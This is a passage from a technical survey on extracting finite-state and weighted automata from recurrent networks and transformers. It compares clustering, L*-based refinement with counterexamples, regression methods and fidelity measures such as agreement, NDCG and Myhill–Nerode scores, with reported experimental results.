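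| Method | Headlines | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows set to zero | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Uniform rows | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Rows estimated from similar clusters | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a fraction α staying in place | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The same, with additional sentences | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Setting missing rows to zero performs so badly because a single unfamiliar word can remove all the weight, leaving the automaton with no prediction. Most of the improvement comes from the rule for filling rows. The context step adds only one or two points, and it makes the automaton's label probabilities less similar to the network's. On the headlines, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The context step therefore suits users who need only the label.

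Wei and colleagues' final figures of 0.84 and 0.94 are higher than Zhang and colleagues' 0.77 and 0.86, but the two groups trained different networks, and Wei and colleagues did not run the borrowing method on theirs. Even with uniform rows, agreement on the toxic comments was 0.77 in one paper and 0.86 in the other, so the set-up alone can account for a difference of nine points.

Their tests contradict some of the advice for small alphabets, where too many clusters are usually safer than too few. As they raised the number of clusters from 10 to 50, agreement fell steadily when they filled missing rows uniformly or with zeros, because each additional cluster brought more missing rows. Their own filling rule was much less sensitive to the number of clusters. It did better than uniform filling when β was below 0.7, and best when β was small, which keeps most of the weight in place. They did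 not test β = 0, so it remains unclear how much the estimates from other clusters contribute.

### Using the matrices to find words that the network separates

If two words have similar transition matrices, the network treats them alike, whatever they mean. Wei and colleagues searched for pairs of words with similar general-purpose embeddings but different matrices. One such pair is "exercise" and "sports". The network assigned the headline "exercise helps her age swimmingly" to the health category with a probability of 98.9%. When "sports" replaced "exercise", it assigned the headline to the sports category with a probability of 92.7%.

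They used such pairs to generate misleading headlines by replacing each headline's most influential word. Replacing it with its nearest neighbour by embedding caused an error in 17% of cases. Choosing a neighbour with a different matrix raised this to 34%, or 44% under a looser standard of similarity. Some replacements change the meaning, and a reader might also classify the second headline as sports. Even so, the comparison shows that the matrices contain information about the network, although the automaton sometimes predicts the wrong label. It also shows a weakness of borrowed rows, since a word's nearest neighbour can affect the network very differently.

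### Weighted extraction and large alphabets since 2025

Recent work has tried other ways to handle large vocabularies, mostly on small problems. Slimi and colleagues use lattice automata, which do not require a list of words. Each transition is labeled with a box, which is an interval for every coordinate of the input vector, and any input inside the box can trigger the transition. The user first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes. The program then builds a prefix tree and merges its states, as Merrill and Tsilivis do, enlarging each box to cover the recorded inputs of its class.

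The finished automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted, but can be wrong about others. For the decimal versions of the Tomita grammars, the classes were negative and non-negative numbers. Word embeddings would be harder to divide. If "exercise" and "sports" were in the same class, two recorded texts could have the same sequence of classes even though the network accepted one and rejected the other. The user would then have to start again with smaller classes.

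In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (2025), Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose building the WFA from a Hankel matrix and using clusters of hidden states to look for the WFA's errors. Each error would add prefixes and suffixes to the matrix. They have not yet implemented the method, and every word would still need its own block of the matrix.

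Working with characters instead of words keeps the alphabet small. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* applies k-means to networks that inflect words, and extracts transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. To observe more transitions, the researchers ran the networks on new combinations of dictionary forms and grammatical tags. The extracted transducers produced the correct form for 99% of test words in Chichewa but only 38% in Tagalog, where transducers written by hand reached 78%. These figures measure accuracy on the task, not agreement with the network. The extracted transducers were less successful at predicting pronunciation and modernising old spellings, possibly because the networks read from left to right and the correct output can depend on later letters.

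### No error bound for new text

None of the clustering methods tested on words guarantees a limit on how often the automaton will be wrong about new text, so the test results are only estimates. With 8,000 headlines, random sampling error is about one percentage point, but the estimate applies only to headlines from the same source. Choosing the settings on the same test set also makes it too optimistic. Agreement could be much lower on texts with more rare words, because they depend more on filled rows.

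A spectral method can provide a bound, but it is impractical for a large vocabulary. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for all texts up to a chosen length. The method uses a Hankel matrix with a row and a column for every possible text up to that length. For the 17,317 words in the headlines and a maximum length of just two words, the matrix would have about 300 million rows and as many columns, or 9 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the method would need another matrix of the same size for every word. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues have not implemented it on a real model.

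## Refining the clusters with counterexamples

Clustering methods fix their groups of hidden states before they build the automaton, and they have no way to detect afterwards which group was too coarse. L* can correct its mistakes, but only when given counterexamples. The algorithm that Weiss and colleagues presented in 2018 uses each method to correct the other. L* proposes one DFA, and a rough partition of the hidden states gives a second. If the two differ, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on a string or two shows which. Depending on the result, the program either gives L* a counterexample or splits a region of the partition.

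### Comparing the two automata

The program builds the partition automaton with the search that Omlin and Giles used on their grid, continuing only from regions it has not reached before. It compares this automaton with the hypothesis from L* during the search. Each time it feeds a symbol to the network, it takes the same step in the hypothesis and records which hypothesis state goes with which region.

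L* constructs minimal DFAs, in which any two states differ on some continuation. If the hypothesis and the partition automaton are equivalent, each region must therefore correspond to exactly one hypothesis state. Several regions may correspond to the same state, since the partition automaton can have redundant states.

Weiss and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict:

- **Classification conflict:** the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on the string read so far. That string is a counterexample, and L* gets it immediately.
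- **Clustering conflict:** two strings u and v lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states.

A clustering conflict takes more work to resolve because either automaton could be wrong. The program first runs the hypothesis from the states it reaches on u and v until it finds a separating suffix s, a continuation that one state accepts and the other rejects. The hypothesis therefore classifies u·s and v·s differently, while the partition automaton classifies them the same way because it maps u and v to one state. The program then runs the network on both strings. If the network classifies either string differently from the hypothesis, that string is a counterexample to the hypothesis. If the network matches the hypothesis on both, the hidden states for u and v behave differently, so the program splits their region and restarts the comparison.

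If several strings have already reached the region, the program tries the suffix after each of them. It splits the region only if none of these tests produces a counterexample. When it has several counterexamples, it returns the shortest, because long ones often made the DFA much larger without making it more accurate on other strings.

### A worked conflict

Tomita's grammar 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, shows both outcomes. Suppose the network has learned it perfectly and L* has already received the counterexample 000, so the hypothesis is the correct DFA with states A to D. The partition still has a single region containing every hidden state.

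The comparison starts with the empty string ε, which pairs the region with state A. After the symbol 0, the hypothesis is in B, but the hidden state is in the same region as before. This is a clustering conflict between ε and 0. The shortest suffix that separates A from B is 00, so the program runs the network on 00 and 000. The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as the hypothesis predicts, so the partition is wrong. The program then separates the hidden state for 0 from the one for ε.

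If each split also puts all other hidden states on the correct side, two more conflicts follow:

| Strings in the same region | Hypothesis states | Separating suffix | Strings to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and 0 | A and B | 00 | 00 and 000 |
| 0 and 00 | B and C | 0 | 00 and 000 |
| 00 and 000 | C and D | ε | 00 and 000 |

The same two test strings decide all three conflicts. The third split leaves four regions, one for each state, and the comparison succeeds.

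By then the program has examined the hidden states for only nine strings, none longer than four symbols. These nine strings are the row labels of L*'s table, so L* had already recorded whether the network accepts each one. The only new evidence is that the hidden states fell into the expected regions.

Suppose instead that the network wrongly accepts 11000. L* has not queried this string, and the comparison above would not find it either. The hidden state for 1 falls into A's region, which the search has already explored, so the search never reaches 11.

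A finer partition could reveal the error. If 1 and 11 each have their own region, the search continues to 110. Suppose the hidden state for 110 lies in the same region as the one for ε. The hypothesis puts 110 in B and ε in A, so 00 is again the separating suffix, and the strings to test are now 00 and 11000. The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects 11000. This time the hypothesis is wrong, and 11000 goes to L* as a counterexample.

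### How the program splits a region

To split a region, the program trains a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest margin it can find. Here it separates the hidden state that triggered the conflict from the hidden states that reached the region earlier, and the boundary can be curved. Each split divides only the conflicted region, so it adds one region however many units the network has. If the classifier cannot completely separate the new state from the earlier ones, later conflicts can trigger further splits. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also combine L* with a partition of the hidden states, but they divide the states with flat boundaries (hyperplanes).

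The first split is much more aggressive. The program finds the ten coordinates in which the conflicting hidden states differ most and cuts each coordinate halfway between their values. This produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, far fewer than a grid over all the units would.

Weiss and colleagues tested how much the method depends on this first split and on a second precaution, trying a few extra strings before accepting a hypothesis. The extra strings were either 100 short random ones or one that the network accepts and one that it rejects. Without these measures, the program usually accepted the first hypothesis from L*, which often had only two states. Average agreement with the networks was between 54% and 75%, compared with at least 88% on the same networks with both measures.

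The first split also creates nearly all the regions. In a later experiment with poorly trained networks, the final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 regions on average, so the support-vector machines had added only about five to eleven. The search for counterexamples therefore relied mostly on a fixed division into boxes, with a few corrections.

### What is guaranteed

Every counterexample is real, because the network has classified the string. Every state of the extracted DFA is also necessary, as always with L*, so a bad partition can slow the extraction but cannot add states to the result.

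Each later split is similarly justified by two strings that the network classifies differently although their prefixes shared a region. In the first split, this justifies only separating the hidden states that caused the conflict, and the program draws the other boundaries without evidence that they matter.

A successful comparison does not prove that the DFA matches the network, because both automata can make the same mistake, as they would for the network that accepts 11000. The comparison also gives no error rate, unlike a PAC test.

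### Results on small regular languages

The journal version, published online in 2022 and in a 2024 issue, reports extraction times under one second for each Tomita grammar, compared with under two seconds in 2018, though its GRUs were smaller. These grammars were too easy to show whether the partition helps. L* with random sampling alone also extracted all seven, in about ten seconds each, and the combined method found its first counterexample for grammars 3, 4 and 7 among its extra random strings.

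Random DFAs are a harder test. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues recovered the exact language from 36 of 54 networks. For the journal version, they trained 180 networks on random DFAs with five or ten states and three or five symbols, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. On the same networks, they also ran a grid that cuts the range of each unit in half, and k-means clustering with seven values of k from 1 to 31. For k-means, they kept the DFA that agreed best with the network on a test set.

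The table shows results for DFAs with ten states and three symbols, averaged over ten networks per row. Agreement is measured on random strings of 100 symbols. The grid method usually ran out of time before its DFA was complete, so the table gives its coverage, the share of these strings for which it had found every transition.

| Network | Accuracy on its task | L* and partition: states | L* and partition: agreement | k-means: agreement | Grid: states | Grid: coverage |
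|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 0.91 | 68 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 77,538 | 0.44 |
| LSTM, 100 units | 0.99 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 83,402 | 0.32 |
| LSTM, 500 units | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 64,720 | 0 |
| GRU, 50 units | 0.94 | 76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 100,417 | 0.27 |
| GRU, 100 units | 1.00 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 103,488 | 0.34 |
| GRU, 500 units | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 82,378 | 0 |

The largest networks gave the smallest DFAs because they had learned the language, whereas the small ones had learned something more complicated. The combined method was also faster on the large networks, taking 12 to 16 seconds with 500 units and about 30 seconds with 50. Its running time therefore depends more on what the network has learned than on the size of its hidden state. The 100-unit GRUs had an average accuracy of 100% after rounding, yet their DFAs averaged 23 states, compared with ten in the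 correct DFAs, so at least some of these networks deviate from the language in ways that the test set did not reveal.

Wherever the grid covered any strings of this length, its agreement on those strings was at least 97%. But it created tens of thousands of states in 500 seconds and still covered fewer than half of the strings. In the 2018 experiments, it often created more than 60,000 states within the 1,000-second limit. Weiss and colleagues suggest that its accuracy may partly be an artefact, because a grid this fine can put every hidden state in its own region.

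The comparison with k-means is less conclusive. On GRUs trained on five-state DFAs, k-means did about as well as the combined method. It did worse on the ten-state DFAs and much worse on LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues don't explain the difference. The limit of 31 clusters probably hurt its performance. For the 100-unit GRUs in the table, the best k was 31 in all ten runs, which suggests that more clusters would have helped. In Muškardin and colleagues' later results, a ten-state DFA often needed 40 to 80 clusters. The combined method's first split produced over a thousand regions.

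### Balanced parentheses

The partition is most useful when random strings rarely reveal anything. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses with lowercase letters in between. The training sets had about 44,700 strings each and nesting up to depth 11, and both networks classified all of them correctly. Each method then had 400 seconds to extract a DFA:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Counterexamples found | Greatest depth | Agreement on training strings |
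|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random sampling | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random sampling | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

With the partition, no counterexample took more than 14 seconds to find, and nearly all were as simple as possible, such as ((())). Random sampling took 231 seconds to find its last counterexample for the LSTM, a 24-symbol string made up mostly of irrelevant letters.

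One of the last strings found for the GRU was unbalanced, but the network accepted it. The next hypothesis no longer matched balanced parentheses to any depth, because L* was now learning the network's mistakes. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced only DFAs that roughly resembled nesting to depth 3 and also accepted some unbalanced strings.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Extraction can expose such errors even if it never produces a usable DFA. For example, the LSTM trained on email addresses had perfect training and test scores. L* ran out of time on this network, but the program had already found seven counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. The network wrongly accepted three of them, "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", as email addresses, although none contains an @. It correctly rejected the other four, which the hypothesis had accepted.

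In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than the valid address that Weiss and colleagues had supplied. K-means, again with up to 100 clusters, returned a DFA that rejects everything.

Another LSTM, also with perfect training and test scores, was trained to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct DFA for this language after 9.5 seconds. The program kept comparing the DFA with the network for another 85 seconds and then found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no digit except 1. After 400 seconds, the DFA had 118 states. With a one-minute time limit, the program would have returned the correct DFA, and the network would have seemed to have learned the language.

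A GRU trained on simple lists in brackets gave a similar result. Its DFA reached 441 states and agreed with the network on every training string and every random string in the evaluation. The errors the DFA exposed included a list with two commas in a row and no closing bracket.

### Where the time goes

Filling L*'s table after a counterexample can take much longer than comparing the two automata. Weiss and colleagues trained 40 networks on random DFAs with ten states and ten symbols, reaching average accuracies between 74% and 79% with the usual training. They then ran extraction with time limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run, L* spent at least 314 seconds filling its table after a single counterexample.

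More time therefore helped only a little. The partition automaton did not improve at all:

| Network | Time limit | States in the hypothesis | Agreement of the hypothesis | Agreement of the partition automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 50 s | 116 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| LSTM, 50 units | 1,000 s | 810 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| GRU, 100 units | 50 s | 141 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GRU, 100 units | 1,000 s | 780 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

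Because of these figures, measured on the training strings, the program returns the hypothesis when time runs out. Weiss and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. L* tests each state with a growing list of suffixes, while the partition automaton uses only the verdict and the next step from each region. The program also looks for a counterexample before it considers a split, so most disagreements improve the hypothesis and leave the partition unchanged. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant, such as the 2014 TTT algorithm, which avoids redundant queries.

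### Language models as acceptors

The same program can extract a DFA from a network that predicts the next symbol. The network counts as accepting a string if it gives every symbol, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least a chosen threshold t. Such a network can be trained on valid strings only. Raising t makes the accepted language smaller.

Weiss and colleagues tried this on two languages that are not regular. The first consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. With t = 0.1, the DFAs were correct for up to 20 of each letter when the 400 seconds ran out. The second has three kinds of brackets and three neutral letters. After 128 seconds, L* had a 26-state DFA that recognised many correct nestings up to depth 3. The DFA grew to 47 states after the next counterexample revealed irregularities in the network, which accepts, for example, the incorrectly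 nested string [([a]]).

They also tried drawing counterexamples from the network's own distribution instead of using the partition. The first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* could not build another hypothesis from it before time ran out. When they limited samples to ten symbols, L* proposed 23 hypotheses, but the last one accepted strings such as ]]]}, which the network rejects. The partition had produced a short counterexample of this kind early on.

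### From clusters to regression

After reading a string, a WFA has a weight on every state, so a region of hidden states cannot simply be matched to one state of the automaton. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the partition with a function that takes the network's hidden state after a string and predicts the WFA's vector of weights after the same string. The program learns this function by regression from the strings it has tried so far.

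The WFA comes from a weighted version of L*, in which the table is complete once the row for every one-symbol extension is a linear combination of existing rows. The method allows for noise, despite Eyraud and Ayache's objection that the completeness condition is too strict. It ignores independent directions in the table that are smaller than a threshold, and it lowers the threshold if the same counterexample comes up twice.

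To answer an equivalence query, the program searches for a string on which the outputs of the network and the WFA differ by at least e, which was 0.05 in the experiments. It keeps a queue of candidates that starts with the empty string, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the candidate with the highest priority and run both machines on it. If their outputs differ by at least e, return it as a counterexample.
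2. If the candidate shows that the regression function is inaccurate in this area, fit the function again.
3. Count how many of the strings tried so far have predicted weight vectors close to the candidate's.
4. If the count is at most M, a number chosen by the user, add every one-symbol extension of the candidate to the queue. Their priority is higher the further the candidate's predicted vector lies from those of all earlier strings.

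If the queue becomes empty, the program accepts the WFA. Two vectors x and y count as close if the sum of βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all n states is less than e²/n, where βᵢ is the final weight of state i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the WFA's outputs for x and y then differ by less than e. The vectors must match more closely at states with a large final weight, because those states affect the output more.

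Like the method for DFAs, this one returns only real counterexamples and cannot prove that the two machines agree. The regression function determines where to search and when to stop, so a poor fit can end the search too early. The search may also never end if the predicted vectors are so scattered that few lie close together. Okudono and colleagues added a rule that accepts the WFA once the most promising candidate is longer than 20 symbols, the maximum length in training.

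They tested the method on LSTMs trained to imitate random WFAs with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols. For comparison, they also ran a breadth-first search, which tries strings in order of length and gives up a fixed number of strings after the position of the last counterexample. These are the averages for networks trained on uniformly sampled strings, with outputs between 0 and 1:

| Search | Mean squared error | Time |
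|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 0.00055 | 6,625 s |
| Regression, M = 5 | 0.00044 | 6,394 s |
| Breadth-first, 500 strings | 0.00159 | 1,778 s |
| Breadth-first, 3,000 strings | 0.00053 | 5,078 s |
| Breadth-first, 5,000 strings | 0.00042 | 6,549 s |

An error of 0.00044 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02, so the WFAs are accurate. But in this setting, regression has no clear advantage over breadth-first search given a similar amount of time.

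Regression did better in a second experiment, where all occurrences of a symbol in a training string had to be adjacent, so aabccc was allowed but aaba was not. With M = 2, it had the lowest overall error on test strings that followed the same rule. Okudono and colleagues suspect that the network behaves unpredictably on forbidden strings, and that using these as counterexamples makes the WFA less accurate on allowed ones. Choosing a small M deliberately keeps the search from exploring forbidden strings, but also makes it less likely to find the errors on unusual inputs that Weiss and colleagues were looking for.

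The method is slow with larger alphabets because every candidate adds one extension per symbol to the queue and the table also grows. For WFAs with ten states and M = 5, extraction took 338 seconds with 4 symbols, 1,302 with 6 and 5,311 with 10. With 15 symbols, every run reached the 10,000-second limit.

Okudono and colleagues also trained an LSTM on a function that no WFA can compute. The function gives a string of parentheses and digits the value 0 if its parentheses are unbalanced and 1 − (1/2)ᴺ if they are balanced, where N is the greatest nesting depth. With M = 5, the extracted WFA had three states and recognised balanced strings up to depth 1; raising M to 15 gave six states and depth 2. For the networks trained on random WFAs, the extracted automata took 0.023 milliseconds per string on a CPU, while the networks took 30 milliseconds on a GPU, about 1,300 times as long.

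## Measuring how faithful the automaton is

Fidelity is how closely the automaton matches the network, and accuracy is how well it performs the network's task. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test strings. One automaton recognises the true language, and another copies the network exactly:

| Automaton | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the true language | 100% | 90% |
| Equal to the network | 90% | 100% |

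The first automaton is the better classifier, but it reproduces none of the network's errors, so it is useless for finding them. An automaton's accuracy doesn't determine how often it agrees with the network. A third automaton could also be 90% accurate but misclassify a different 100 strings, so it would agree with the network on only 800.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this conflict the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. When the network misclassifies a string, an automaton can copy the mistake and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. The standard evaluation framework of the time, by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, required both. Zhou recommends ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate model that people can read, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. For the second goal, an automaton that is more accurate than the network is a poor result,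 because it doesn't show how the network works.

The goal of the TAYSIR contest was to copy networks, so Eyraud and colleagues scored the entries against the networks' outputs even where they knew the true labels. One network, an LSTM that separates enzymes from other proteins, classified only 60% of its test data correctly. The best entry still copied this network faithfully, disagreeing with it on 0.8% of the strings used for scoring.

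### Agreement on labels

The agreement rate, which Zhang and colleagues call the consistency rate, is the share of test strings that the automaton and the network label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the automaton has captured nothing of the network's behavior. Two entries for another TAYSIR network had error rates of 0.0725840 and 0.9274160. These add up to 1, which suggests that one entry accepted every string and the other rejected every string. If so, a program that ignores its input agrees with this network on 92.7% of the test strings.

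Balanced agreement corrects for this by averaging the agreement on strings that the network accepts and the agreement on strings that it rejects. Suppose the network accepts 73 of 1,000 strings, and an automaton matches it on 60 of these and on 900 of the other 927. Its agreement is 96.0%, barely above the 92.7% that an automaton would get by rejecting every string. Its balanced agreement is 89.6%, whereas rejecting every string would get 50%. The drawback is that half of the balanced score depends on only 73 strings, so each mismatch on them lowers the score by about 0.7 percentage points.

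Length can hide failures in the same way. Tomita's grammar 4 forbids three 0s in a row, and the longer a random string is, the more likely it is to contain them. The last column shows how often an automaton that rejects everything agrees with a network that has learned the grammar perfectly:

| Length | Random strings in the language | Agreement when rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
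| 20 | 21% | 79% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Agreement appears to improve with length, although the automaton is equally uninformative at every length. The results therefore need a balanced score for each length, since either a breakdown by length alone or a single balanced score for all lengths would mislead here. Random sampling produces almost no accepted strings of 100 symbols, so the tester has to construct them, for example by following the automaton and avoiding its dead state. The automaton accepts every string built this way, but changing a symbol or two in each may produce some that only the network accepts.

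### Agreement on probabilities

For networks that predict the next symbol, the counterpart of the agreement rate is the word error rate. This is the share of predictions for which the automaton and the network disagree on the most likely symbol. A disagreement counts in full even when the top two symbols are nearly tied. For example, if the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 and the automaton gives them 0.38 and 0.40, the prediction counts as wrong.

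Mean squared error is the average of (A(w) − N(w))² over the test strings w, where A(w) and N(w) are the probabilities that the automaton and the network give to w. This works well when the probabilities are of similar size, but the probability of a whole string shrinks with every symbol. If the network gives each of ten symbols a probability of 0.5, the string has a probability of about 0.001, and an automaton that returns 0 makes a squared error of only about one in a million. The errors in the TAYSIR contest were so small that Eyraud and colleagues multiplied them by a constant before combining them with the scores for memory and time. Rescaling gives the error more influence on the total score, but the most probable strings, which are usually short, still dominate the error. Comparing next-symbol probabilities, as weighted L* does, avoids this problem.

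Any average can also be small even when rare differences are large. If the outputs differ by 1 on one string in 10,000 and match on the rest, the mean squared error is 0.0001. Marzouk and de la Higuera study the worst case, the largest difference over all strings, but testing a finite number of strings gives only a lower bound on it.

### How a ranking score can hide disagreement

Many extraction papers also report normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares rankings. The SPiCe contest used it for scoring, and Weiss and colleagues adopted it for weighted L*. After a given prefix, let a₁, …, aₖ be the k symbols that the automaton considers most likely, in order, and let b₁, …, bₖ be the network's top k. P(x) is the probability that the network gives to symbol x. Then

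NDCGₖ = [Σ P(aₙ) / log₂(n + 1)] / [Σ P(bₙ) / log₂(n + 1)]

where both sums run from n = 1 to k. The first place counts fully, the second counts 0.63, the third 0.5, and so on. The final score is the average over all test prefixes, and 1 is the maximum. The automaton's own probabilities matter only through the order they produce.

Suppose the network gives three symbols probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and the automaton swaps the first two in its ranking. With k = 3, the numerator is 0.38 + 0.63 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.742 and the denominator is 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.750, so NDCG is 0.99. If this happened after every prefix, the automaton would score 0.99 without ever agreeing with the network on the most likely symbol. Even the reverse order would score 0.88, because the ranking always includes all three symbols.

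Published results show the same effect:

| Extracted automaton | NDCG | Agreement on the top label or symbol |
|---|---|---|
| QC data set, missing rows filled uniformly (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| SPiCe 3, weighted L* (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| SPiCe 1, weighted L*, one state (Weiss and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| SPiCe 1, clustering (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.95 |

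The third automaton has a single state, so it gives the same ranking after every prefix. An automaton can therefore score 0.89 on this problem without using the string.

With two labels, the range of possible NDCG scores is even narrower, because a wrong label still scores at least 0.63. Zhang and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.77 on toxic comments with uniform rows. The NDCG therefore had to be at least 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.63 = 0.91, and they measured 0.94.

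The last row of the table shows that the opposite can happen too. If the network gives its top five symbols probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the automaton ranks the same symbol first but fills the other four places with symbols to which the network gives almost no probability, agreement is perfect and NDCG₅ is 0.48. Zhang and colleagues' method may be prone to this because it builds each state's label distribution only from the symbols that the network ranks first, so a symbol that always ranks second gets no weight.

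The choice of measure can determine which automaton looks best. On one synthetic problem, Ayache and colleagues obtained the best perplexity with 32 states and the best NDCG with 96. On another, they obtained the best perplexity with 79 states and the best NDCG with 42.

### Choosing the test strings

Every one of these scores also depends on the strings. There are four common sources:

- **Data from the network's intended use.** These show how often the automaton will be wrong in practice, but they contain few unusual inputs. For networks that predict the next symbol, researchers can also sample strings from the network itself, as Weiss and colleagues did.
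- **Uniformly random strings.** These don't depend on anyone's idea of a typical input. But most of them are meaningless in tasks such as language, and if every string up to a maximum length is equally likely, most are long. Over two symbols, half of all strings of up to 20 symbols have exactly 20, and only 0.1% have ten or fewer.
- **Strings longer than those in training.** These can reveal hidden states that drift and automata that are correct only up to some depth of nesting.
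- **Strings chosen to cause disagreement.** These are the best way to find errors, but the share of them that cause disagreement is not an error rate for any other set of strings.

A study of chess shows how much the source matters. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on the move lists of chess games and tested whether they would make illegal moves. They compared the networks with the rules of chess, not with extracted automata, but the problem of choosing test sequences is the same. The network played black, and white always played legal moves. With a network trained on ten million random games, the share of games in which it made an illegal move was:

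| How white chose its moves | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The network's own preferred legal move | 17% |
| The legal move the network considered least likely | 52% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

The way test games are generated can also change which network does better. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on games by chess engines and another on games by people. When white moved at random, the network trained on human games made illegal moves in 11% of games, against 15% for the network trained on engine games. When white played the network's preferred moves, the engine-trained network did better, with illegal moves in 19% of games against 29%.

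The most effective strategy in the table has a direct equivalent for extraction, which is to choose at each step the symbol that makes the outputs of the network and the automaton differ most.

### When the test finds no disagreement

An automaton that agrees with the network on every sampled string can still disagree with it on others. If the two disagree at rate p, n independently sampled strings reveal no disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the PAC test. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 strings without a disagreement, the true rate could still be 0.3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 strings without a disagreement. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one disagreement and 6.3/n after two.

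The bound applies separately to each group of strings. If the network accepts 73 of 1,000 strings and the automaton agrees on all 73, the bound for accepted strings is 3/73, or about 4%.

The test strings also have to be independent and new. Weiss and colleagues calculated NDCG on 2,000 prefixes, but they took all the prefixes of each sampled string. If the strings had 20 symbols each, 2,000 prefixes would come from only about 100 independent samples. Strings that the learner used as counterexamples aren't new, because it has already corrected the automaton on them. Strings used to choose the number of clusters aren't new either.

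Finally, the bound covers only the kind of disagreement that the test measures. Weiss and colleagues' equivalence check used up to 500 samples to detect next-symbol probabilities that differed by more than 0.1. Passing limits the share of samples with such a difference to about 0.6%. The one-state automaton for SPiCe 1 passed, although it disagrees with the network on the most likely symbol 38% of the time.

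### Testing which prefixes belong together

An automaton specifies structure as well as outputs, since it treats all prefixes that lead to the same state as equivalent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test this kind of equivalence.

Checking one symbol at a time can give a high score to a network that doesn't track the state at all. In a simplified version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A network that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction whenever no column is full. With 1,000 rows, this is true of more than 99% of positions. The network scores this well because two different boards usually allow the same moves for a long time.

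The test therefore uses suffixes long enough to separate two states. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states consists of the suffixes that the first accepts and the second rejects, provided that both accept every shorter beginning of the suffix. In the DFA for grammar 4, state A (no 0s just read) and state B (one 0) both allow either symbol next, and the boundary between them contains only the suffix 00. Vafa and colleagues define three scores:

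- **Compression precision** uses two prefixes that lead to the same state. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same suffixes after both, and 0 otherwise.
- **Distinction recall** uses two prefixes that lead to different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces, accepting the suffix after one prefix and rejecting it after the other.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the network's own boundary between the two prefixes that really separates the two states.

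A network that predicts probabilities rarely gives a symbol a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a suffix as accepted if every symbol in it has a probability above 0.01. Balogh and Jelasity criticise this threshold as arbitrary. If a symbol's probability moves from 0.011 to 0.009, the score of a pair can change even though the network's behaviour has hardly changed.

The main experiment used transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true DFA has one state for each combination of current intersection and destination. All the networks almost always predicted a legal turn:

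| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores helped predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half of the turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the network trained on random walks still completed 93% of its routes, while the other two networks completed none.

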